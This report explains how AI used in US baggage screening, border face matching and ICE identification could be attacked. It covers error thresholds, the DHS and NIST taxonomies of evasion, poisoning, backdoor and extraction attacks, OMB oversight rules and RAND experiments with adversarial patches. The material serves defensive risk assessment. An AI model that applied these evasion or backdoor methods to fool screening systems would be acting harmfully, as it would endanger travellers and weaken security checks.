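# Assessing AI-enabled threats to baggage screening, border identity checks and law enforcement tools

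## How AI is used in security screening and how it can be attacked

Security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that has learned to recognise patterns from large numbers of examples, to find prohibited items in luggage, check that travellers are who they claim to be, and identify people in investigations. Two threats to this work are usually called adversarial AI: attacks on the AI systems themselves, and hostile uses of AI against the people and procedures around them. In the United States, agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) do much of this work. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs airport checkpoints, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls the borders, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) makes immigration arrests. The harm an attack could do depends at least as much on what happens after the model fails as on how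 easily it fails, since an error that an officer catches does little harm.

In a checkpoint's computed tomography (CT) scanner, an X-ray camera spins around the conveyor belt and takes hundreds of images of a bag (TSA, 2020). Software builds a three-dimensional picture from them, and detection algorithms search it for explosives, including liquid ones, and other threats. The output is in effect an alarm or no alarm. The officer also sees the picture and, according to TSA's *Computed Tomography*, can rotate it 360 degrees, which older two-dimensional machines did not allow. If the bag needs a closer look, officers inspect it.

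A few metres earlier, the same traveller showed a passport or other identity document. A camera at the podium takes a live photograph, and software compares it with the picture on the document. This is verification, or one-to-one matching, in which the system checks whether the traveller matches the one identity they claim. TSA's *Facial Recognition Technology* describes a scanner that also helps the officer check that the document is genuine and see the traveller's flight and vetting status. The officer then directs the traveller to expedited, standard or enhanced screening. An impostor who passes therefore gets the screening level of the person named on the document. If the faces do not match, the officer follows TSA's standard identity procedures. Travellers may also decline the photograph and go straight to a manual check.

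In the third case, there is no claimed identity to check. ICE and CBP agents have used an app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025, according to a DHS inventory of AI systems reported by FedScoop. An agent photographs a person, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, according to a DHS privacy document summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the software compares the face with stored records and returns possible matches with names and dates of birth. The agent must then judge whether any of them is the person photographed. If the search finds no matches, the agent can take contactless fingerprints and search those. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026)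 reported that the government databases behind the app held more than 1.2 billion face images.

Identification, or one-to-many matching, means searching for one face in a stored set of many, called a gallery. The DHS inventory describes Mobile Fortify as helping with "identity verification", which fits the agent's aim but is misleading because the software performs identification. Verification and identification produce errors at very different rates, even with the same algorithm.

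### Errors and thresholds

A detector's miss rate is the share of real threats that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Face matching has two corresponding error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that the system accepts as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it rejects.

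Systems of this kind generally compute a score and compare it with a threshold that somebody has chosen. Suppose a bag detector scores every bag from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at or above the threshold. Testers run 20 bags with a threat inside and 1,000 harmless ones, with these (invented) results:

| Threshold | Threats missed, of 20 | Miss rate | Harmless bags flagged, of 1,000 | False alarm rate |
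|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 30% | 20 | 2% |
| 50 | 2 | 10% | 80 | 8% |
| 30 | 1 | 5% | 250 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches four more threats, but officers open 60 more harmless bags. Lowering it from 50 to 30 catches only one more threat and adds 170 searches. At a checkpoint that handles 10,000 bags a day, nearly all of them harmless, thresholds of 70, 50 and 30 lead to roughly 200, 800 and 2,500 hand searches a day. The agency needs a better model or a better image to reduce both missed threats and false alarms, because no choice of threshold lowers both at once.

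These rates also come from bags that nobody had prepared to fool the detector. If a smuggler can lower one bag's score to 25, that bag gets through at every setting in the table, however well the detector performed on average in testing.

Face matching involves the same trade-off. A stricter threshold lets fewer impostors through but sends more honest travellers to the manual check. When a system searches a gallery of faces, the chance of a false match also depends on the gallery's size. If the false match rate for a single comparison is *f* and the gallery holds *N* other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, provided that the comparisons are independent. If *f* is 1 in 100,000, a random impostor has a 0.001% chance of matching a single passport photograph, but a search of a gallery of 100,000 other people has about a 63% chance of returning at least one false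 match. With a million people, a false match is almost certain, and a search returns ten on average. Operators of large galleries therefore have to either set a far stricter threshold, which misses more people who are in the gallery, or rely on a person to judge a list of candidates.

The error an attacker needs varies from case to case. A smuggler needs baggage screening to miss an item. An impostor at an identity check needs a false match, while a wanted person whose face is searched against a database needs a non-match, or perhaps a match to somebody else. A single accuracy figure for face recognition is therefore of little use for assessing these threats.

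### The three categories in the DHS guidelines

In April 2024 DHS issued safety and security guidelines on AI for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the drafting, which followed from an executive order by President Biden. The guidelines sort the risks into three groups: "Attacks Using AI", "Attacks Targeting AI Systems" and "Failures in AI Design and Implementation" (Paganini, 2024, *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats*). These groups also fit a security checkpoint well enough.

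In attacks using AI, the attacker uses it to help plan, enhance or scale up a physical attack or a cyber compromise, according to the definition reported by ClearanceJobs. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells in its *Security Snippets* lists autonomous malware and social engineering among the examples. The target need not contain any AI. At a border, the obvious example is a synthetic or altered face, such as a morph, which blends two people's faces so that both people may match it.

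The second category covers attacks on the agency's own AI. Hogan Lovells' list includes manipulation of algorithms or data, evasion, interruption of service, and extraction of a model or of information from it.

AI systems can fail without an attacker because of flaws in their design or implementation. An agency may maintain a system badly or buy one that works poorly outside the conditions in which it was tested, and staff may trust it too much or too little. For example, an agent who accepts the first name on a candidate list without looking closely at the photograph is relying on the system too much, and the consequences for the person named could be as bad as those of a deliberate attack.

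The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the department's internal watchdog, has classified the detailed findings of a recent audit of TSA's face recognition. The published summary reports a "significant weakness" in the protection of passenger data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a checkpoint vendor could extract images of passports and driver's licences without TSA's knowledge. This does not establish that anyone took the images, but they would be useful to anybody who wanted to impersonate the people in them.

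The audit shows that an attacker may have easier options than fooling a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) makes the general point that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, assuming the attacker has access to the computers. This assumption is important because a vendor's employee may have that access, while a passenger with a suitcase does not.

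The categories also overlap. Someone who presents an AI-generated face to a face matcher is both using AI and attacking it. This overlap is a minor inconvenience for an assessment, as long as assessors don't count the same incident twice. "Adversarial AI" covers the first two categories but not the third, although poor design often gives attackers an opening.

### Kinds of attack on a model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides the second category much more finely. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published the final version in March 2025. The paper separates predictive AI, which classifies or scores things, from generative AI, which produces text or images. The bag detector and both face systems are predictive. Within each branch, the paper sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's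 goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. It leaves out conventional cyber attacks and failures without an adversary, so it would not cover the vendor's access to TSA's images.

**Evasion** means changing the input to a trained model, but not the model itself, so that it gives a wrong answer. In the laboratory this often means changing an image so slightly that a person would not notice, but the best-documented security case in the taxonomy involved cruder methods. In the second half of 2020 the company ID.me, which checked identities for state unemployment offices, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else, which biometrics specialists call presentation attacks. The figure counts only the attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many succeeded. At least one person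 seems to have got through. Federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had verified fake driver's licences with ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

Attackers use crude methods elsewhere as well. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed 4,600 uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made with simple image edits rather than the optimisation methods that dominate the research literature. Attackers may still use the sophisticated methods against a checkpoint, but an assessment should probably start with the simple ones.

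In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker corrupts the data or the model during training or updating so that the system fails later. Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which routine monitoring usually reveals. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. In face recognition models, researchers have planted backdoors triggered by ordinary objects that a person wears. To exploit such a backdoor, an attacker has to influence the training data and later control what the camera captures.

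Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. The incidents they list involve services that kept learning from whatever the public sent them, including Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files for analysis. A passenger could not poison a bag scanner this way if its software changes only when the manufacturer issues a new version. An attacker would have to reach the manufacturer's data or code, and Vassilev and colleagues call protection against this kind of supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem.

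**Privacy attacks** extract information about the training data from a trained model. In membership inference, the attacker queries the model and uses its answers to infer whether a particular record was in the training set. For example, if developers trained a police model on photographs of suspects, an outsider with access to it might learn that the police hold a picture of a certain person, which could be enough to warn that person of an investigation. In model inversion, the attacker tries to recover the data itself, though the results tend to resemble the training images without reproducing them. Copying photographs from a badly protected server is ordinary data theft because it doesn't extract anything from the model, though the effect on the people pictured may be similar.

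**Model extraction** also counts as a breach of privacy in the taxonomy, because it exposes the model itself. The attacker sends queries to the model and uses the answers to build a copy. An exact copy is impossible, and even one that always gives the same answers would take a prohibitive amount of computation in the worst case, but an approximate copy may be enough. Researchers got past the email protection system of the security company Proofpoint by training a stand-in model and applying what they learned from it to the real one. An attack is said to transfer when it is built on one model and works against another. Extraction therefore tends to be a step towards evasion, because the attacker can practise on the copy. It also requires many queries, which are easy to send to an online service but much harder to run through a scanner with officers standing beside it.

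### Where the subject came from

This research predates most of its present applications. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to theoretical work in 1988 and to studies in 2004 that showed how to get past simple spam filters. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks and other models, and the field then grew quickly. It reached physical security when researchers showed that wearing certain items could make a face recognition system miss a person or mistake them for someone else.

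In a strategy text filed with NIST, DHS (2021) listed the adversarial use of AI among the dangers facing the country. In April 2023 Dimitri Kusnezov, who headed the department's Science and Technology Directorate, told an industry panel that the agency needed more awareness of "the adversarial side of AI". He was discussing deepfakes and automated infrastructure as well as screening, but mentioned that TSA alone takes 5 million images a day, according to Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm*. The first version of the taxonomy followed in January 2024, as NIST notes, and the infrastructure guidelines came three months later.

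The directorate also produced a study, *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats*. According to CISA's *Partner AI Publications*, it introduces the concepts of adversarial AI and explores future threats, risks and mitigation strategies. Its stated purpose is to help the department develop a "risk-informed approach" to reducing those threats and its own vulnerabilities.

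## Listing the systems and what each one decides

An assessment starts with a list of the AI systems an agency uses. The list should include systems still in trials, since an attacker can exploit them as easily as finished products. The assessor then writes a record of about one page for each system.

The record starts with the decision that the system's output affects, stated concretely, such as "whether an officer opens the bag" rather than "threat detection". It then describes the input and who controls it. A smuggler packs the suitcase and so controls most of what appears in the scan, while a person on a watchlist has no such control over the list. The record also gives the error an attacker would want, the human check on the output, and the fallback (what staff do when the system fails or is turned off). The vendor entry covers whether an outside company built the system and what access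 it still has. Finally, the record names who each kind of error would harm. These are often different people, and an agency may hear from only some of them, such as delayed travellers who complain, because nobody reports a weapon that went unnoticed.

### A completed record

The face check at a TSA checkpoint works well as an example because the agency has published a fair amount about it.

| Item | Entry |
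|---|---|
| System | Face match at the checkpoint podium, part of the second-generation Credential Authentication Technology scanner |
| Decision | Whether the traveller is the person pictured on the document, and therefore whose screening level (expedited, standard or enhanced) applies |
| Input and who controls it | Live photograph: the traveller controls their face and anything on it, and TSA controls the camera. Document photograph: the issuing authority controls it, though the applicant may have supplied the picture, and a forger controls a fake |
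| Error an attacker wants | A false match, which lets an impostor through under another person's name |
| Human check | An officer at the podium sees the result and directs the traveller to screening |
| Fallback | Manual identity check after a mismatch or a refusal, and presumably during an outage |
| Vendor | Outside supplier, with the access to document images that the inspector general's audit criticised |
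| Harm from a false match | Other passengers and crew, if the impostor avoids enhanced screening; the person impersonated |
| Harm from a false non-match | Honest travellers, through delay and extra questions |

Travellers may decline the photograph and have an officer check their identity instead, so an impostor can choose whichever check seems easier to fool. Better matching software therefore reduces the risk only until the officer becomes easier to fool than the camera.

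The officer is also more likely to catch a false mismatch than a false match, because only a mismatch prompts a second look. TSA does not keep the photograph after a match, except in limited tests of the technology, so investigators who later suspected an impostor would ordinarily have no checkpoint image to examine. It is reasonable to give up that evidence to protect travellers' privacy, but an assessor should record the gap.

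### The department's own list

Federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, so an outsider assessing DHS can start there. The department posted its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) put the total at 238 uses. CBP had 83 of them and ICE had 51, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. The article has no separate count for TSA, but it must be below 104, the number left for TSA and the rest of the department combined.

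MeriTalk, another government technology outlet, reported 209 "active" uses from the same release. The most likely explanation for the gap of 29 is that the larger total includes retired systems. The inventory has a "retired" stage, and Nextgov notes that the previous year's list included seven law enforcement uses that DHS had already retired. However, both outlets report the same 86 law enforcement uses, 49 at CBP and 29 at ICE. If both counted correctly, all 29 extra entries fall outside law enforcement. That is possible, but one outlet may have paired a subtotal with the wrong total.

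Neither figure is a count of systems in operation. The inventory also has stages for pilots and systems still in development, and "active" appears to cover both. An assessor who wants to know what officers are using has to check each entry's stage, and even the listed stage may be wrong. In January, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but a later version gave its start date as June 2025.

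Face recognition accounts for a large part of the inventory. MeriTalk counted 38 biometric uses, 30 of which involve faces, and CBP and ICE run about two-thirds of the 38. The inventory grew from 67 entries in 2023 to 158 active ones in December 2024, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. Some of that growth presumably reflects better reporting as well as more AI.

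### What "high-impact" means

The inventory labels some uses "high-impact", a term from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that has legal force or a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses qualify. In law enforcement, these include face matching, weapon detection and the tracking of private vehicles. In any setting, they include one-to-many biometric searches in public places. The list does not name one-to-one checks at airport podiums, so their status may depend on whether the checkpoint counts as law enforcement.

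The label triggers seven duties. The agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, which a reviewer outside the development team examines and an official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system in use;
- train its operators;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer the people affected a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
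- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that falls short.

Pilot programs are exempt from the duties if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a duty for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

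These rules do little about adversarial AI. Vought's memo lists deliberate evasion among the factors that create risk, but none of the seven duties requires a test by someone trying to fool the system. The closest duty, monitoring for harm to performance and security, applies once the system is in use. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may query it and observe the answers, or send the vendor test data and accept the results. A baggage detector could therefore meet every requirement without anyone testing whether a bag can be packed to evade it.

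### Compliance after the deadline

In January, several important systems did not yet comply. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that ICE had not completed an impact assessment for Mobile Fortify and had no fail-safe or appeal process for it. The app had by then been in use for eight months.

In July, more than three months after the deadline, DHS published a revised inventory dated 12 June. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, asked what had happened to those systems between April and July. The inventory doesn't show whether DHS finished the work on time and published it late, or kept using systems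 that the memo required it to stop using.

A completed entry may also contain little information. For Mobile Fortify, DHS now states that it has sufficient monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, but it gives no monitoring results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The same article reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found the required information in the January version. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, nevertheless concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. Both findings may be right, since the first concerns whether the fields are filled in and the second concerns what readers can learn from them.

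ICE moved a licence plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status, and gave no reason. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress". The exemption for pilots applies if the tool's use really is small and temporary, but if agents still use it as they did before, ICE has changed only the paperwork.

DHS has since loosened its internal rules. A revised directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions for high-impact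 systems should continue to apply. But Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expects that a capable official could explain away any conflict.

So most of DHS's high-impact systems now comply on paper, but outsiders have almost no means of telling how well the safeguards work.

### The disputed classifications

Much of the argument is about systems that are not labeled high-impact. In January DHS classed 46 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", nearly as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact. Its usual reason was that the AI only supports an officer's decision.

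One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants for ICE. DHS argues that ELITE's output is not a principal basis for any action affecting the person, because it is limited to address data that officers review before they act. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) rejects the general argument about human review, on the grounds that people cannot assess an AI's output without being influenced by it. Just Security had made a related point about the previous inventory, that DHS seemed to read "a principal basis" as the main factor in a decision when it need only be an important one.

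Under the memo, a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the presence of an officer does not determine whether a use is high-impact. But according to a footnote, AI can also form part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result. Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore has to depend on what each tool does.

The critics' case is strongest for CBP's surveillance towers, which watch stretches of the border and alert agents when the software detects what looks like a person. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents. Froude replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. DHS's reliance on agents to check the software also raises a security objection, because they can review only the alerts they receive. Someone crossing the border wants the software to miss them, and if it does,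 no agent checks unless a patrol or another sensor picks the person up.

The July revision also downgraded a few uses that DHS had accepted as high-impact in January. CBP downgraded an identity tool, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, without giving a justification and erased the safeguard information it had entered. Bowman told FedScoop that this may have been the most troubling entry, since CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence. DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use with face recognition to look for fraud in visa applications. The department describes it as an advanced search function whose results are not a principal basis for any decision. Bowman considers a written reason the minimum requirement for any downgrade.

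Answer Engine, a TSA screening tool, was the only use that moved the other way. DHS described the tool's safeguards but marked the appeal process as not applicable, although Bowman believes the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

An assessor should not use the label to decide which systems to record. It was designed around the harm that government decisions can do to people, but a smuggler may have strong reason to defeat a tool that has little effect on anyone's rights.

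### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act relies on a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes some uses in law enforcement and border management, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). Not every system in those fields qualifies, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. The Act has its own exception for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, which could lead to arguments much like the American ones.

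The duties for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the duties start in August 2028.

Once they apply, the European duties will be more specific about attacks than the OMB memo. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. But the Act's biometric category leaves out one-to-one verification whose only purpose is to confirm a claimed identity. Airport screening equipment comes under separate aviation security law, and the Act only requires lawmakers to take its standards into account when they write new rules for that equipment.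 Face searches by police and border officers are therefore more clearly covered than bag scanners or passport checks.

### What the inventory leaves out

Even a completely accurate inventory would leave the records incomplete. DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary* describes fields for the vendor, stage, fail-safe and appeal process, but not for who controls the input or which error an attacker would want. Performance figures are also scarce. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that contractors had supplied most of the tools in the 2024 version, and that only 16% of those entries reported any performance measures.

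The inventory omits some systems by design. DHS says that it covers only unclassified and non-sensitive uses, and OMB's memo does not apply to AI in national security systems. Just Security noted that the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which may use AI to analyse Americans' social media posts, follows a separate framework that requires no public disclosure. An outsider can only note that such systems are missing, but an assessor with a security clearance should list them separately.

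Other systems have been left out with less justification. According to Nextgov, the inspector general reported in February 2025 that DHS had initially omitted 66 uses from its mandatory reporting, including ICE's face recognition system. GAO had earlier recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its entries, and has since closed that recommendation as implemented.

Shared services are harder to spot because they may escape notice even when they are on the list. CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which receives Mobile Fortify's photographs, also compares faces for TSA, as Potomac Officers Club's *Machine learning* reported when DHS belatedly added it to the inventory. ICE says in its own entry for Mobile Fortify that it "does not own and did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind it. An assessor working from ICE's entries alone would find an app whose most important component belongs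 to someone else. The assessor should trace each photograph to the software that compares it and give that software its own record. A corrupted update or an outage in that software could affect several missions at once, even though the inventory lists each one separately.

Partner agencies have AI tools of their own. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the FBI, part of the Justice Department, listed 50 AI uses for 2025. FedScoop's *AI use case inventory* reports that the FBI's senior AI official has since put the number of approved uses at 139. The Justice Department acknowledges that its inventory is incomplete because of legal limits on what it can share. The federal inventory requirement does not cover state and local police. Froude mentions reports that CBP agents have searched Flock's nationwide network of licence plate readers,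 and agents can act on the results whether or not DHS lists the network as its own. The simplest way to find these tools is probably to ask officers which screens they look at before they stop or search someone.

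## Working out what an attacker would need

Once the assessor has recorded which error an attacker would want from a system, the next step is to work out how hard that error would be to cause. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, prepared a short brief for DHS called *Evasion Attacks* (Farrell, 2023). It gives three conditions for fooling a trained model. A model must exist, the attacker must have some way of getting data into it, and the attacker must get the output they want without raising an alarm.

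Farrell's condition is that a model exists and is fixed, meaning that the attacker cannot alter its training or anything else about it. Altering the model is a poisoning attack, which requires a different kind of access, usually through a supplier.

An attacker can have digital or physical access to the input. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the image file before the model receives it. Farrell gives the example of a doctored photograph of one film star that a face recognition model identified as another. In a physical attack, the attacker changes something in the world, which the sensor then records. For example, researchers put tape on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a speed limit sign. Passengers ordinarily have only physical access.

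Farrell expects attackers to keep their changes small, because an attack is over once somebody notices it. How small the changes must be depends on who is looking. A mask that would go unnoticed at an unattended camera may be obvious to an officer standing a metre away.

These conditions lead to six questions that an assessor can ask about any system. Can the attacker control what the sensor records? How much do they know about the model? How many times can they try, and what do they learn from each attempt? How much money, time and skill does the attack require? How likely are they to get caught?

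Farrell distinguishes three kinds of attacker by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker can see the training data, the architecture (how the model's layers fit together) and the parameters (the numbers it learned in training). A grey-box attacker sees some of these, and a black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers also use "black-box" for an attacker who has never had access to the target and has to build a substitute. That attacker is considerably worse off and is probably closer to an airport smuggler's position, so an assessor should check which meaning a study uses before applying its results.

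Systems also differ in how much feedback they give an attacker. An online service may return a confidence score, which lets the attacker see that a change helped even if the answer stayed the same. A yes or no answer gives the attacker less information. A traveller sees at most whether an officer pulls the bag aside, which officers also do for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the chance of getting caught, so the two should be assessed together. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, ends in arrest with probability *c*, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance of succeeding before an arrest is *s*/(*s* + *c*). With a 5% chance of success and a 20% chance of arrest per attempt, the attacker eventually succeeds 20% of the time. If the chance of arrest is only 0.1%,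 as it might be against an anonymous online service, the same attack eventually succeeds 98% of the time. If the attacker also gets useful feedback, *s* rises from one attempt to the next, which further increases the chance of eventual success.

### How much knowledge helps

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured what an attacker gains from knowing the target. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published the study in 2022 to help the Department of Defense judge which attacks on military AI were practical.

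The team trained a small neural network to sort colour photographs into ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. They used CIFAR-10, a standard laboratory dataset of about 60,000 images, each only 32 by 32 pixels. The network classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Other models do much better on this dataset, but the team had to train many networks, so they chose one that was quick to train.

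To attack it, they used a well-known method that works out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then shifts all the pixels accordingly. The calculation requires a model. An attacker who doesn't have the real one has to train a stand-in, compute the changes on that, and hope that they transfer. Zhang and colleagues tried five levels of knowledge:

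| What the attacker had | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 65 | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture, but not the parameters | 63 | 10% |
| The architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| The training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these (black-box) | 55 | 18% |

The white-box attack reduced the network's accuracy to slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten equally common classes. An attacker who had never had access to the model, used other training data and guessed the architecture wrongly did almost as much damage, so keeping the model, data and architecture secret preserved ten percentage points of accuracy.

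The study nevertheless advises the military to protect its parameters and training data. The better argument for this is that an attacker without them has to do the work of collecting and labeling data and training a substitute. Zhang and colleagues concede in a note that leaked details gave only minor advantages in their experiment. The one-point gap between knowing the architecture and knowing the data is too small to show which matters more.

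The black-box attack may not work as well elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 may be so alike that the stand-in ended up very similar to the target. They tested this by blurring the stand-in's training pictures, to imitate an attacker with a different sensor, and the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. But blurring is a mild change, and to build a stand-in for an airport scanner, an outsider would need a large set of labelled scans from a comparable machine, some of them showing real threats. Such scans are hard to get, while photographs of faces are easy to find, so the result is probably a better guide to face matching than to bag screening, although the study tested neither.

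It also assumed digital access to every pixel, which no passenger has.

The team looked at two defences, and both reduced accuracy. The first was to split the training data, build several models and keep spares in case someone stole the one in use. With three models, each had only a third of the data, which lowered accuracy under a black-box attack to 10–12%, against 18% for a single model trained on everything. The second defence scrambled the images before they reached the model, in a way the attacker could not easily copy. This made attacks much less effective but cut the model's ordinary accuracy by 20%. In a bag detector, a loss on that scale would mean more missed threats or more false alarms every day, to protect against an attack that might never happen.

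### From the screen to the field

Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote site of foliage and desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. In some runs they added adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to confuse object detection software. They used three detection models and assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of all of them.

When the team added patches to images digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. Printed patches had much less effect. They could stop the software from locating the Jeep properly, and at 100 feet it detected the vehicle as two separate objects. Above roughly that height the effect disappeared, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The models were not very good even without patches, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often labelled the vehicle a building.

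The team estimated that, at realistic surveillance distances, a patch might have to be as big as a football field, which would rule it out for anything that moves. They added that even if a patch worked 99% of the time, the software would still identify a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, because video has 30 frames a second. That calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. A patch that fools the software in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so the true interval would be longer.

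The team tested radar only in simulation. Reflectors added to the images cut a detector's score for finding and classifying vehicles from 57% to 32%. After retraining on such images, the detector scored 56%. So a defender who knows about an attack can often remove its effect quickly. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks meant to hide something are designed to go unnoticed. If a bag gets through, the agency may have no example to retrain on.

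The study's best evidence that simple methods can work comes from tests of software that identified people from recordings of them speaking Mandarin Chinese. The software was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack, which adds a computed and almost inaudible distortion, reduced this to 70%. Lowering the volume had less effect, reducing accuracy to 75%, but adding ordinary static reduced it to 56% and lowering the recording quality reduced it to 32%.

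The comparison between the sophisticated attack and the cruder methods was not quite fair. The sophisticated attack was built to fool transcription software, and it could be made to do so every time if the attacker delivered the sound file digitally. In a trial over a radio link, static spoiled both the altered and the unaltered recordings. The cruder methods also leave traces that a defender could look for. The comparison still shows that an attacker may not need a sophisticated method.

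Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are a smaller risk to the military than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge, are hard to deliver, and are often more expensive and less effective than simpler methods. They also could not reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that the original papers showed cherry-picked examples.

This only partly applies to airports. The patches failed mainly because the attacker could not control the camera's distance and angle. At a checkpoint the distance is short and varies little, and a bag scanner is the same machine every time. Video also gives the software thousands of chances to recover from a mistake, whereas a suitcase normally goes through the scanner once. However, the smuggler has to influence a three-dimensional scan instead of a photograph, and officers are nearby. Researchers have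 attacked X-ray baggage detectors directly, which is a closer test than the Jeep experiments, and that work belongs with the assessment of baggage screening.

The study also considered only attempts to hide objects and left out decoys, which an attacker could use to overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms. It excluded attackers who had broken into the defender's network, on the grounds that they would have more destructive options than editing images. That is sensible for a battlefield, but an intruder in a border system might well prefer a single unnoticed false match to anything destructive.

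### The stages before the attack

The attackers in the RAND experiment already had a model when they started. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the whole field habitually starts from this point. A real intrusion begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out what the target is and how it responds. Papers on evasion tend to skip to exploiting the weakness, so they leave out the question of whether anyone would have noticed the preparation.

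Eykholt and colleagues' main example is an attack on hospital software that flags suspicious access to patients' records. The original paper assumed that a doctor or nurse could fully know the detection model. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get software that the IT department runs, and why nobody would question the request. The original paper also covered an attacker who knew only 30% of a week's access requests, but that is still nearly 25,000 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know about 140. An IT employee might have the necessary knowledge, but could presumably bypass the software altogether.

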